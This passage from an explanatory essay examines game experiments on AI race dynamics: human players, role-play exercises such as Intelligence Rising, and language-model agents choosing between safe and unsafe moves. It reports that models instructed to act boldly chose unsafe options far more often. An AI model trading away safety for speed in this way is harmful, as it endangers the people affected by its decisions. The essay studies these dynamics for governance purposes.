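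Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed that people's first attempts at a game can be a poor guide to how they play later. A fairer test of the race model would have people play dozens of races with new partners and show them what other players earned. If they then played much more safely at 90% than at 60%, the single-race result would mostly reflect inexperience.

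Researchers could run a similar test with language models by recording each model's payoff against every other and simulating users who switch to the more successful ones, as in the studies of language-model populations described earlier. But with seven models that each follow a few patterns, there would be little variation for selection to act on.

### From the laboratory to real developers

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, such as monitoring and credible commitments to safety. Participants' responses to their rival's last move somewhat support this, because a developer that can see its rival acting safely may be more willing to do the same. But participants always saw their rival's choices, at no cost and without error, so the experiment can't show how much difference monitoring would make.

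The setback in the experiment also differs from the dangers people usually associate with advanced AI, because it hurts only the company that caused it, and only if that company wins or ties. If a disaster could hurt everyone, a developer that had fallen behind could no longer take risks without endangering itself. Players who are behind might then take fewer risks, or they might give up on safety because they can't control what their rival does. The same game with a shared setback would be a better guide to how people might behave in a real AI race.

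Role-playing exercises can include far more of the real situation than a game with only two choices, but they produce a different kind of evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018 in which participants explore how AI might develop and learn about its possible dangers. The paper's insights come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, not from a comparison of groups that played under different conditions.

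The results for language models are more directly relevant to developers who delegate decisions to AI agents. The instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from one extreme to the other raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, had almost no relation to their unsafe choices. A personal trait is different from an instruction, but a company could clearly change how its agent trades speed against safety by telling it to be bold.

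The number of competitors had no such consistent effect. The race model predicts that safety is harder to sustain with more developers, and Pham and colleagues ran races among three, four and five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, so these figures are too uncertain to support or contradict the prediction.

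Real developers can also use more careful rules than copying a rival's last move. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stated that the company "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under this conditional strategy, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

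A conditionally safe player retaliates in full after a single unsafe move, even an accidental one. A developer that followed OpenAI's stated rule would respond more slowly and only in part, which should make escalation less likely. It would also give up less safety if it misjudged what its rival had done. But outsiders would find its response harder to predict, because the company itself decides whether the conditions are met.
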